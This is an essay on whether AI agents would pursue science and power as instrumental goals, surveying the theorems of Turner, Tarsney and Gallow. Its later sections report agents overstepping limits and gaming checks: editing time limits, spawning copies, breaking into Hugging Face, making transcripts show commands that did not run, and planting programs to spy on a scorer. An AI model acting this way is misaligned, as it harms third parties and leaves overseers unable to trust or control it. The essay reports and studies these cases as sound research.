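Bostrom used the word "singleton" for an agent that has no serious rivals and can decide on its own what happens in the world. He thought a superintelligent singleton would probably want to perfect many technologies, including spacecraft that repair and copy themselves. But he gave reasons it might leave some technologies undeveloped.

A singleton may not develop a technology because it foresees that it will never use it, or because developing it would take more resources than the expected benefit justifies. The formula already accounts for both reasons. If the singleton discounts future benefits very steeply, even a useful invention can fail to justify the resources. Old methods that use few resources may also be good enough. For example, a paperclip agent that needs only one box of clips has no reason to build an automated steelworks.

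A singleton may also have a final value that rules out certain research. For instance, designers might give the disease agent a final aversion to creating new pathogens, which would count against such work even if it led to a faster cure. An earlier promise not to develop a technology could have a similar effect, since it might still bind the agent after it became inconvenient.

Bostrom's remaining reason is that some technologies could threaten the singleton's own stability. A world government might avoid inventions that would make rebellion easier, even if they had good uses. It might also avoid easy ways of making weapons of mass destruction, because those weapons could cause havoc if the government later collapsed. The argument that a free tool can't hurt its owner fails in these cases, because others may become able to use the tool too.

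Most of these reasons rule out particular technologies but not others. Only a very high discount rate, or a final value that forbids a great deal, would remove most of the agent's interest in invention. Bostrom also observed that a singleton would lack some of today's reasons for developing technology, such as arms races. Competing agents might therefore build weapons that none of them would want without rivals.

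### Goals with a ceiling

The research formula assumes that more output is always better. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and can make one per period needs 32 periods. If it has 100 periods, a faster machine seems pointless. If it has only 30, it will fall two clips short, so it might want to spend 20 periods inventing a tool that makes four clips per period. Once it has its 32 clips, though, it would seem to have no further use for technology or resources.

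Bostrom argued that even this agent might go on acquiring resources without limit. An agent that maximizes expected utility acts to raise the probability that it has succeeded, and it can't be certain that it has made 32 clips to the right specification. It could use extra resources to count and measure them, then check again in case the first test missed something. Each test would help much less than the one before. But if testing had no relevant downside and no other action had higher expected utility, the agent would keep testing.

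Suppose success is worth 1 to the agent and failure 0, and there is a 1% chance that one of the clips is faulty. Each check has a 90% chance of finding a fault if there is one, and the agent can then repair it. The first check raises the probability of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. These gains never reach zero, so if checks have no downside, the agent never has a reason to stop.

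Now suppose that each check carries a penalty of 0.0001 in utility, equivalent to lowering the probability of success by 0.01 percentage points. The agent stops after two checks, because the penalty for a third would outweigh its benefit. Even if the penalty were 100,000 times smaller, the agent would stop after seven. A small penalty is therefore enough to end the checking in this example.

However, the resources it uses have to matter to the agent. People have other uses for electricity and time, but an agent that wants only 32 paperclips does not. Its designers would have to make it care how much it uses, or give it other goals that require the same resources. Omohundro suggested building limits on resource use into an agent's goals, though he expected the pressure to acquire more to remain.

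An agent might also find a way around a badly chosen penalty. Suppose the designers penalize only the agent's own effort, and building a machine to do unlimited checks takes no more effort than doing one check. The agent would gain almost the full 1 percentage point for the effort of a single check, so it would prefer building the machine to making two checks itself. The machine could then use any amount of electricity without increasing the agent's penalty.

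Better technology can also weaken the limit. If the energy needed for each check is what holds the agent back, and it finds a way to test clips with a tenth of the energy, another check may become worthwhile. Bostrom made a similar point about an agent that cares only about its home planet. It could use resources from space to calculate better ways of managing the planet and to build stronger defenses. Each addition might help very little, but with self-copying spacecraft, gathering more resources would also take very little effort.

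Wanting to be certain can also lead an agent to do science. In the example, every check is independent, but a faulty ruler gives the same wrong measurement every time. After using the ruler twice, the agent may learn more from a new kind of instrument than from a third measurement. If it gave up nothing by doing such research, even an agent with a very modest goal could have reason to study optics or the structure of steel.

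Another approach is to give up maximizing. In 1956, Herbert Simon proposed agents that "satisfice," meaning they accept any plan that is good enough. If the paperclip agent needed only a 99% chance of success, it could stop without making any checks. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that a satisficing agent might also accept a drastic plan, such as building a second, powerful agent to pursue the goal. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of discussion notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, suggests further research on how to ask for ten paperclips without also asking the agent to use the whole universe to slightly improve its odds of success.

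## Do agents pursue whatever would be useful to them?

Faster chips would help the pi agent, but that doesn't mean the agent will try to design them. Thorstad distinguishes three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that many agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the stronger claim that they would do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

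Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he writes that he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow gives a more ordinary reason for not pursuing something useful. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail anyway.

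Even Goal Realization is less clear than it looks. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If it means making success more likely, we have to specify which alternative we are comparing against. Two years of chip research may give the pi agent more digits than keeping its old computer, but fewer than buying the same chips from someone else.

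The argument about science and technology depends on Goal Pursuit. The research formula partly supports it, because it includes the output an agent gives up while doing research, but it covers only agents with a single goal that grows with output. Several researchers have tried to prove a more general result.

### Counting goals at a fork

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in certain environments most goals favor keeping options open. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a reward. It follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. They asked what someone could predict about the agent's actions without knowing the reward of each state.

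Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to one end state, A, where the agent stays for good. The right path leads to a junction where the agent can choose among three other end states, B, C and D. If the four end states' rewards come independently from the same distribution and no two are equal, each end state is equally likely to be the best. Three of the four are on the right, so an agent that cares only about where it ends up goes right three times in four.

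Turner and colleagues counted rearrangements of rewards so that their result would not depend on one distribution. Any four different rewards, such as 5, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Six of these put the largest reward on A, and 18 put it past the junction. They call an action optimal for "most" reward functions if, for any starting set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements favor the action as favor the alternative.

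The proof works by swapping rewards between end states. For every assignment that makes A the best end state, exchanging the rewards of A and B gives an assignment that makes B the best. So at least as many assignments favor going right as going left. Exchanging A with C or D gives two more assignments that favor going right, so the ratio is three to one. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that at least three-quarters of rearrangements favor avoiding shutdown in a small environment with one shutdown state and three other places to stay. They suggested that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying at once the best choice.

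The fork can represent an agent's choice between carrying on with the tools it has (left) and doing research that could lead to any of three new technologies (right). Research would then be the better choice for three-quarters of random goals, but only if several assumptions hold.

One assumption is that the agent cares about the differences between B, C and D. If B, C and D are three chip designs that would give the pi agent the same number of digits, their rewards always rise and fall together. The chance that research is better then drops to one half.

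Another is that research takes no time. Suppose instead that the agent can reach A at once but needs *T* periods of research to reach the others, earning nothing meanwhile, and that each period's reward counts for a fraction *d* of the one before. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that research is the better choice is

0.75 × *d*ᵀ.

With 20 periods of research, this is 61% at a discount rate of 1% per period and 27% at 5%. So impatience, which made research a poor investment in the earlier example, can reverse the prediction here.

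Turner and colleagues similarly warn that a detour that gives an agent more power may not be optimal. They measure a position's power as roughly the average reward an agent could obtain from there across many possible reward functions. In one of their environments, an agent can take a slower route to a position from which it can reach three end states, or a quicker route to two of them. The slower route gives it more power, but when rewards are drawn at random, that route is optimal only a third of the time.

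The agent also has to know how to reach the end states past the junction. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with five end states, two of which are almost impossible to find by trial and error, because only one action out of an astronomically large number leads to each. Suppose each end state's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent that knows nothing and acts at random gets 1/2 on average. Once it can steer to the three easy end states, it can pick the best of them and averages 3/4. If it knows how to reach all five, it averages 5/6. The environment is the same throughout, so the whole gain comes from a better world model, which makes this the part of their work most directly relevant to science.

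Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent AI systems will seek power. Their theorems cover optimal policies in environments that the agent can observe completely, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. A chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. In their 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues also conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad objects that an agent with many options open might use them to benefit humanity or save the whales, if those were its goals.

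### Power as a larger option set

Tarsney wanted a result that assumed less about the agent's goals and surroundings. Turner's agent adds up rewards over time, while Tarsney's can have any utility function over final outcomes. Tarsney's agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy produces a probability distribution over these outcomes. The agent's option set consists of all the distributions it can produce, and it has more power when this set is larger.

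His random agent again has a utility function drawn without favoring any outcome, and he adds that it must not value every outcome equally, since it would then in effect have no goals. When such an agent chooses between two positions, a preference for one kind of position can be convergent in three strengths:

- weakly, if the agent is at least as likely to choose that kind of position as the other;
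- strictly, if it is more likely to choose it;
- absolutely, if it chooses it with probability 1.

The claim has to hold for every distribution that meets Tarsney's conditions. Whether power satisfies this requirement depends on what "larger" means, and he proves a result for each of four meanings.

| Meaning | The larger option set... | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | contains the whole of the smaller set and something more | Strict |
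| Interiority | extends beyond the smaller set in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | contains a relabeled copy of the smaller set and something more | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | extends beyond a relabeled copy in every direction | Strict |

Suppose an agent can bring about outcome 1 or outcome 2, and an invention would let it bring about outcome 3 as well. If agents' preferences are random and no agent finds two outcomes equally good, one agent in three likes outcome 3 best and chooses the invention. The others neither gain nor lose from it, so if they decide by tossing a coin, half of them choose it too. In total, two agents in three choose the invention.

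Suppose an agent can give any one of three outcomes a 50% chance, leaving 25% for each of the others. A general-purpose tool, such as more computing power, would let it raise the 50% to 80% and cut the others to 10% each. An agent that wants only outcome 1 then succeeds 80% of the time instead of 50%. An agent that would be equally happy with outcome 1 or 2 succeeds 90% of the time instead of 75%. Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others gains from the tool, so it chooses the tool.

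Tarsney points out that such agents would also take some risk to improve their position. How much risk they would take depends on their goals. Suppose that trying to build the tool could instead lead to an outcome worth nothing. The agent that wants only outcome 1 would accept any risk of that below 37.5%, while the one that is happy with either outcome would accept any risk below about 17%.

The fork is a case of permuted inclusion, since exchanging the labels A and B turns the single option on the left into one of the three on the right. Tarsney guarantees only that a random agent is at least as likely to go right as left. He shows why he can't guarantee more in general. Suppose one path gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and the other offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). An agent takes the first path if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2,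 and the second if it prefers outcome 2. A random agent is therefore equally likely to take either path, even though the second offers more choice.

Free information fits the pattern of inclusion because the agent keeps every option it had and may gain strategies that depend on what it learns. Good's theorem holds for much the same reason. Tarsney thinks that money, energy and computing power come closer to interiority, though he admits that saying they help with every possible end takes some idealization. By the same test, a faster computer extends an agent's options in many directions, while a machine for bending wire extends them in only a few.

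Inclusion and interiority are very demanding, because most real choices rule out something that another choice would have allowed. If the pi agent spends two years on chip research, it can't spend those two years computing. Tarsney introduced the relabeled versions partly for this reason, but they still leave many choices unranked.

### Why some research projects cannot be ranked

Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One project lets an agent rule out any one of them, which leaves each of the other nine with a 1/9 chance. Another lets the agent raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, which leaves about 8% for each of the others.

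An agent that dreads one of the ten outcomes and is content with the other nine prefers the first project, which rules out the outcome it dreads. The second project would leave an 8% chance of that outcome. An agent that wants one outcome and doesn't care about the rest prefers the second project, which gives it a 25% chance of success instead of 11%.

Tarsney's conditions allow both agents' utility functions but do not settle which type is more common. To judge that, an observer would need to know more about where the agent's goals came from. Tarsney uses an example of this kind to prove that no complete ranking of situations, by power or anything else, can be a convergent instrumental goal in his sense. An agent that is easy to please might work on asteroid protection, while one that is hard to please might work on a speculative breakthrough. If we know only that an agent has some goal,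 we can't tell which of these it would choose, or whether it would choose either over buying more computers.

We can better predict what an agent will do when it could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position can have higher expected utility, whatever the agent wants. Nobody is likely to have such power, but Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. An agent would pass it up only if its prospects were already very good or if pursuing it involved very large risks or sacrifices. He expects convergence to be much less useful for predicting what agents do in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope to get close to absolute power, and pursuing power rules out other good options, such as a quiet private life.

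So we have more reason to expect an agent to pursue research when the research could put it far ahead of everyone else than when it would only make the agent one of many competent researchers.

One agent can have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. He imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could have decided the toppings. Knowledge is often like this, since one agent's understanding of superconductors doesn't reduce another's. Agents that want different things and refuse to defer to each other are more likely to interfere with each other, for instance when two of them want to use the same river to cool their computers.

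### Random desires and unpredictable results

Gallow used similar mathematics and came to a more skeptical conclusion. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent with randomly drawn desires. He assumes that how much she likes each outcome is independent of how much she likes the others, has the same average for every outcome, and is as likely to be above that average by a given amount as below it. Gallow proves that if Sia faces a single choice between two actions, even building a laboratory and dancing the Macarena, she is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other.

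The result is consistent with the three-to-one odds at the fork because it compares complete plans. The fork offers four plans, which end in A, B, C and D. Random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two plans, but three of the four begin by going right. Gallow accepts that random desires produce this bias towards choices that allow more choices later. He also finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance and, in many simple cases, a bias towards keeping one's present desires.

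Gallow finds no general bias towards technological innovation or cognitive enhancement, and he argues that if Sia's desires are random, we should not give better than even odds to her pursuing either. If anything, she may be less likely to pursue them, because it is hard to know in advance what they will lead to. The expected utility of an action with many possible results averages over results Sia likes and results she doesn't, so it tends to be middling, and a middling action is seldom the best of several. The effect can be modest. In his example with three actions, Sia chooses the most predictable one about 38% of the time and the least predictable about 29%.

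Research can give an agent more choices but also leave more to chance, so these two biases may work in opposite directions. Suppose an agent can either take one of five known outcomes or give them up for a research project that ends in a choice between two new ones, and its utility for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. With no bias either way, it would choose the project one time in six, or about 17%. If the agent knows in advance which two new outcomes the project will offer, it chooses the project 29% of the time. If the project could turn out in either of two equally likely ways, each with its own pair of new outcomes, the figure falls to 21%, and it approaches 13% as the number of possible ways grows.

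In an online discussion of a draft of his paper, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger when acting early gives an agent more choices but makes them less predictable. In the example, the answer depends on how uncertain the research is and on the agent giving up the five known outcomes. If research used no resources and the agent could still choose any of those outcomes, research would be at least as good as the alternative for every goal.

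One reply to Gallow is that a superintelligence would find research so easy that it would do it anyway. He answers that a drawback is just something an agent does not want, so assuming that research has only small drawbacks assumes something about the agent's desires. An agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop advanced technology, however easy that would be, because stopping to do so would delay the milk. Gallow's argument removes the step from "almost any goal" to a high probability that an unknown agent will do research. It does not affect the research formula, which assumes an agent that wants more output and has time to produce it.

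### Agents that care about more than one thing

Thorstad's bank robbery example shows that an agent may not pursue something useful because of its other values. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states. A state that seeks power does not necessarily obliterate its competitors, since it may give at least a little weight to the welfare of people in other countries.

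This counts heavily against Catastrophic Goal Pursuit but much less against the claim that agents will do research. The pi agent expects 44 trillion digits if it does chip research and 10 trillion if it doesn't. If it also cared about a river, and counted poisoning the river as equivalent to losing 40 trillion digits, it would refuse to do the research if that meant poisoning the river, because it would gain only 34 trillion digits. If it could build its factory elsewhere without harming anything else it valued, it would go ahead. Unlike robbing a bank, much research breaks no rule, so an agent could have many scruples and still do a great deal of science.

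But its other values would have to include whatever the research might damage, and give it enough weight. An agent that considered poisoning the river only as bad as losing 30 trillion digits would poison it if the research produced more digits than that.

An agent might also dislike an action for its own sake. Tarsney grants that no goal would then be absolutely convergent, because the aversion could be arbitrarily strong. But he thinks that someone who knew nothing about the agent would have no more reason to expect an aversion to seeking power than an attraction to it. This reasoning wouldn't apply to a designer who had deliberately given the agent such an aversion.

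### Do trained systems resemble random draws?

All these results concern goals drawn at random, but developers do not choose goals that way. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

Thorstad gives the example of his own values, which put helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would describe a person who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become that person. Adding more crimes, such as blackmail and murder, increases the number of rearrangements that favor crime but barely increases the chance that he will commit one. Similarly, if an agent's training was reasonably good, a long list of harmful technologies it could invent is weak evidence that it will invent any of them.

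He also argues that the counts depend on how one describes the environment. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland," a large network of states that an agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the counting argument implies that most agents would tend to go there. One could object that an agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then we can no longer predict much about what the agent will do in Dreamland or anywhere else from the number of states.

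Research raises the same difficulty, because someone could divide the possible results of chip research into three end states or three thousand, and could divide the results of doing no research just as finely. Tarsney's result about interiority does not depend on this count, because any agent that prefers some outcomes to others gains from a tool that extends its options in every direction. But the more finely someone divides the outcomes, the harder it is for a real tool to do that.

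Defenders of the argument can reply that a random draw is only a starting point. Tarsney takes the worry to be that if most possible goals favor something, developers may struggle to be very confident before deployment that they have trained out the tendency to pursue it. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent has power-seeking tendencies would be more than enough to worry about, but he is unsure how hard alignment will be. Thorstad expects misgeneralized goals to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on more varied data, partly because language models already show moral understanding.

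When training does go wrong, the resulting goal may still resemble the intended one. Thorstad cites an agent that learned to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Randomly rearranging its rewards probably wouldn't produce a goal so close to the original task. The mistakes that training makes likely are therefore a better guide to whether a trained agent will do research than a count of all possible goals.

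Training could make an AI more or less inclined to pursue science and technology. Developers might reward it for finishing tasks quickly with the tools provided, which would discourage long investigations. If they reward it for solving scientific problems, it may become more inclined to do research than a random agent would be. It might even come to value discovery as a final goal, in which case its research would not be an example of instrumental convergence.

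### Do capable systems maximize expected utility?

Tarsney and Gallow both assume that agents maximize expected utility. A common defense of this assumption is that agents who don't can be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it starts with A, a trader could charge it a small fee to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. It would end up with A again, having paid three fees. Supporters expect training to penalize such losses and so eliminate the preferences that cause them. Tarsney doubts this shows that highly optimized agents must maximize expected utility. Thorstad notes that it may not be obvious that artificial agents are well described as having and optimizing goals, though he bases his own case on other grounds.

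A system can do research for instrumental reasons without being a perfect maximizer. It only has to compare a plan that includes research with one that doesn't, and pick the one it expects to better serve its goal. A company can decide to develop a better machine this way even if its managers have inconsistent preferences about other things.

A system that makes no such comparison may ignore research even when the gains would be many times the effort. If it always works on the next item in a list, it will keep using an old formula to compute digits for a century. A system that copies what human scientists do may run experiments that bring it no closer to any goal. In both cases, the research formula would still correctly show which plan produces more digits, but it would not predict what the system does.

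## What present AI systems do

The theorems about random goals describe ideal agents, so they don't establish whether existing AI systems take up research because it would be useful to them. Only research that a system starts without being asked can test that. If a developer asks a system to prove a theorem, the proof is its assigned goal, and success shows only that the system can do mathematics. If the developer asks it to fill in a spreadsheet and it starts investigating the network it runs on, it may be seeking knowledge as a means to something else.

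AI systems can do some research when people assign it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 problems, associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, that were still unsolved in August 2026. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems.

### Three earlier cases

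OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents are an early example of AI systems using tools without being asked to. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker et al., 2019) describes two teams trained to play in a simulated room with boxes and ramps. The hiders gained points when the seekers couldn't see them, and the seekers gained points when they could. Neither team was rewarded directly for moving objects. Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to barricade themselves with boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the barricades, and the hiders learned to put the ramps out of reach first.

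Two teams with opposite goals came to use the same objects, as the argument predicts. But they learned by reinforcement, a kind of training that strengthens behavior that has led to reward. An agent could learn to push a ramp this way without predicting what the ramp would do.

In 2024, the company Sakana AI presented The AI Scientist, which uses language models to think of machine-learning experiments, run them and write papers about the results. While doing this assigned research, the system also did things nobody had asked it to do. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In one run, it changed a script so that the script kept starting new copies of itself.

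Changing the time limit fits the argument, since more time helps with almost any experiment. But many programmers also extend the limit when a program times out, and a language model trained on their code might do the same without seeing the limit as a rule. The endless copies look like a simple error, since they didn't help with the experiment.

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) tests language models for instrumental convergence. It compares models such as OpenAI's o1, which it describes as trained by direct reinforcement learning, with models trained on people's judgments of their answers. Its hypothesis is that the first group will adopt unrequested means more often. In early experiments, a model told to make money pursued self-replication.

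Another objection to this test is that language models have been trained on many stories about AI systems that escape and copy themselves, so a model that recognizes such a story in a written scenario may simply continue it. Researchers could check this by varying whether copying itself would help the model make money. A model that copies itself to make money should stop when copying is useless, but one that is continuing a story might not. Even a clear result about self-replication would be weak evidence about whether models pursue science or invention.

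### The Hugging Face incident

The largest case so far began in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of those helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks."

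METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' reasons. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote as they worked, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

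Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to use did not allow the attack. ExploitGym's developers estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its version. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for another way to pass and worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, which gave them the right answer to any task. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, reports in a short summary that this took them less than four hours.

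The agents could have submitted these flags and passed. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred from it that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the specified flaw. Although OpenAI had set up no such check, the agents spent the next few days researching how to get past it.

### What the agents wanted to know

METR concluded that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked. They broke in because records of other systems' attempts at ExploitGym might be stored there, and these could show how the scorer had treated those attempts. Early reports gave a different motive. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the benchmark, and OpenAI's August technical report also says that they tried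 to cheat by finding solutions online.

METR's figures come from 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An AI system read their transcripts and labeled every motive it found, so one agent could have several.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
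| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the system had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of them and solutions or records for about 30%.

These numbers are rough. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully, and it notes that the top two motives are hard to separate, since an agent might want records of other attempts to learn about the scorer. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, also produced the labels. METR found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

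Some of the other evidence depends less on the labels. The agents already had a way to produce the flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so an answer key would have been of limited use to them. The attack also grew out of work they had already begun on deceiving the scorer. One of the main organizers hoped that Hugging Face's servers might be connected to the programs the agents had to attack. It asked others to look for a connection, and seemed to lose interest when they found none. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of its computing budget.

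On either reading, the agents were gathering information as a means to passing a test. METR's reading is closer to what the argument predicts, because on it the agents were studying how part of their world works instead of copying an answer. But many had no definite idea of what they would find, and METR says they often acted on a broad hope of coming across something interesting. According to Fortune, Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, similarly thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

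### The research they did

The break-in was one of several projects. The agents also wanted to observe the scorer directly, which was difficult because an agent's run ended as soon as it submitted its answer. One agent proposed leaving behind a small program that would message the others when something read the flag. The first attempts produced false alarms because agents accidentally set off their own programs. A few programs then detected the real scorer. Two days later, after several agents had helped improve the design, one program revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. Later agents used this to aim their programs more precisely.

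The agents also investigated why their computers sometimes returned to an earlier state without warning. They wanted to cause these resets deliberately, because a reset might erase part of a transcript or replace an impossible target program with an easier one they had built. They first suspected that the computers were running out of memory, but dropped this idea when others reported resets with little memory in use. Some thought they saw a regular pattern, but they predicted the next reset incorrectly. Eventually one agent built a system that sent regular signals, so that the others could detect a reset when the signals stopped. METR's impression, which it did not confirm, is that this revealed a minor detail of how resets worked.

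The agents also invented tools. For many target programs, they made altered versions that an agent could attack in the required way. They found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one that had run, and at least 96 transcripts contain small tests of this method. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. None of this gave them a general way past the scorer during the week METR studied.

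No person had asked for these projects, but some agents may have treated messages from other agents as instructions to work on them. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. The agents that started the projects did so without such an assignment.

Agents with different target programs worked on the same general tools, much as the paperclip, pi and disease agents would all want cheaper electricity. However, they all wanted to pass the same benchmark, so this tells us little about agents with very different goals. The tasks that OpenAI found when it looked back through its training records are more varied:

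- An agent had to complete a spreadsheet but couldn't open files that the task linked to. It tried, without success, to gain internet access through a service meant for installing software.
- An agent that lacked a protein database file left a note asking other agents to upload it.
- An agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular time on it, but had no way to set the time. It explored its surroundings, gained full control of the computer and changed the time that way.

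Each of these agents responded to a missing tool by looking for more access than its developers meant to give it. OpenAI searched for this behavior, so the examples don't show how common it is. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described similar incidents and that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies.

### Did they weigh gains against losses?

If the agents did research because it was useful, they should have stopped when it no longer seemed worth the risk, and at least one did. The agent that had first proposed leaving a program behind to observe the scorer prepared a more ambitious version for its own submission. It then estimated that the experiment would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might have more than a 20% chance of ruining its task, so it deleted the program minutes before submitting. The agent compared the experiment's likely benefit with its risk,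 as a value-of-information calculation does, although its percentages were guesses.

How the agents used their time also fits the earlier calculations, in which research is worth doing only if enough time remains to use the results. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. OpenAI found that agents it allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. But an agent that runs for longer also has more chances to find the board by chance, so this pattern would probably appear even if no agent had planned ahead.

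Other behavior is harder to explain as the pursuit of a passing score. Agents installed programs to report on the scorer after they had finished, though this couldn't help them and might interfere with the scoring. Some described this as altruistic. Others tried to crash their own target programs so that the group could see what happened, which would almost certainly make them fail if the experiment didn't work. Many of these agents thought they had little to lose because they had already seen a flag they weren't supposed to have. One with a large budget left wrote that its utility was "maybe already near zero." But METR found that agents routinely shared discoveries that brought them no clear benefit. They seem to have valued other agents' success, or at least to have acted as if they did.

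The agents showed less concern for the people affected. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another continued to explore Hugging Face's systems but decided not to restart or delete its machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset. METR found that such concerns rarely changed what an agent did. These agents considered more than one thing, as Thorstad says most agents do, but their other considerations usually mattered too little to them to stop the research.

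### Habit, role-play or error

The best-supported rival explanation is that training had rewarded this kind of behavior. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software that it could test but not read. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI says this kind of cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that probing of off-limits infrastructure increased during at least one of them. OpenAI also trains its models to cooperate with other agents through an official tool, and thinks this carried over to improvised message boards.

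Habit and calculation can look the same from outside, as they did when Rentschler and Roberts's model learned to explore from reward alone. An agent with the habit "when a tool is missing, search for a way around" would have behaved much like the agents in the incident. Training might also have strengthened a general ability to reason about how to achieve goals, in which case its influence would not count against the argument. New situations should help distinguish the two, because a narrow habit should persist where it is useless, while an agent that reasons about how to achieve its goal should change course.

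The agents' interest did depend on need. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% came from the 22% of all tasks that no model had ever solved, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss one of these tasks as any other. This could be because agents turned to research when the ordinary method had failed, or because a habit of probing takes over after many failed attempts.

Role-play is a second possible explanation. The agents had been told to attack software, and their messages sometimes read like an adventure story, with volunteers, sacrifices and cries of excitement. A model playing a hacker might break into things because hackers do. It could do real damage, but its behavior would depend on its assigned role rather than on what was useful. The training cases are evidence against role-play as a full explanation, because a task like filling in a spreadsheet doesn't suggest the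 role of a hacker.

In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to break into off-limits systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. An agent that cared only about its score would have no reason to obey a request to stay within bounds unless disobeying would lower the score. The instructions may have given the agents another goal or a different role, or the software may have left them fewer opportunities. In any case, the result doesn't look like the behavior of an agent with a single fixed goal.

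The agents were wrong about the scorer and about when resets would happen, and probably wrong to think that Hugging Face might host their target programs. These mistakes determined what they studied, but an agent with false beliefs can still do research because it expects the results to be useful. Believing that the attack was part of the task would be a more serious error. METR checked for this in samples of 10 to 30 transcripts. It found agents acknowledging that their behavior was unintended, and none concluding that OpenAI had meant them to attack Hugging Face.

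### How to tell the explanations apart

A direct test would vary only whether the research was useful. Researchers could tell half of the agents, truthfully and convincingly, that the scorer checks only the flag. Agents that were investigating as a means to their goal should then submit the flag and stop. If the agents kept probing the system at the same rate, habit would be the better explanation. To test for role-play, researchers could put the same kind of obstacle in a task that has nothing to do with hacking. They could also run both tests on versions of the model saved before and after the training that rewarded probing.

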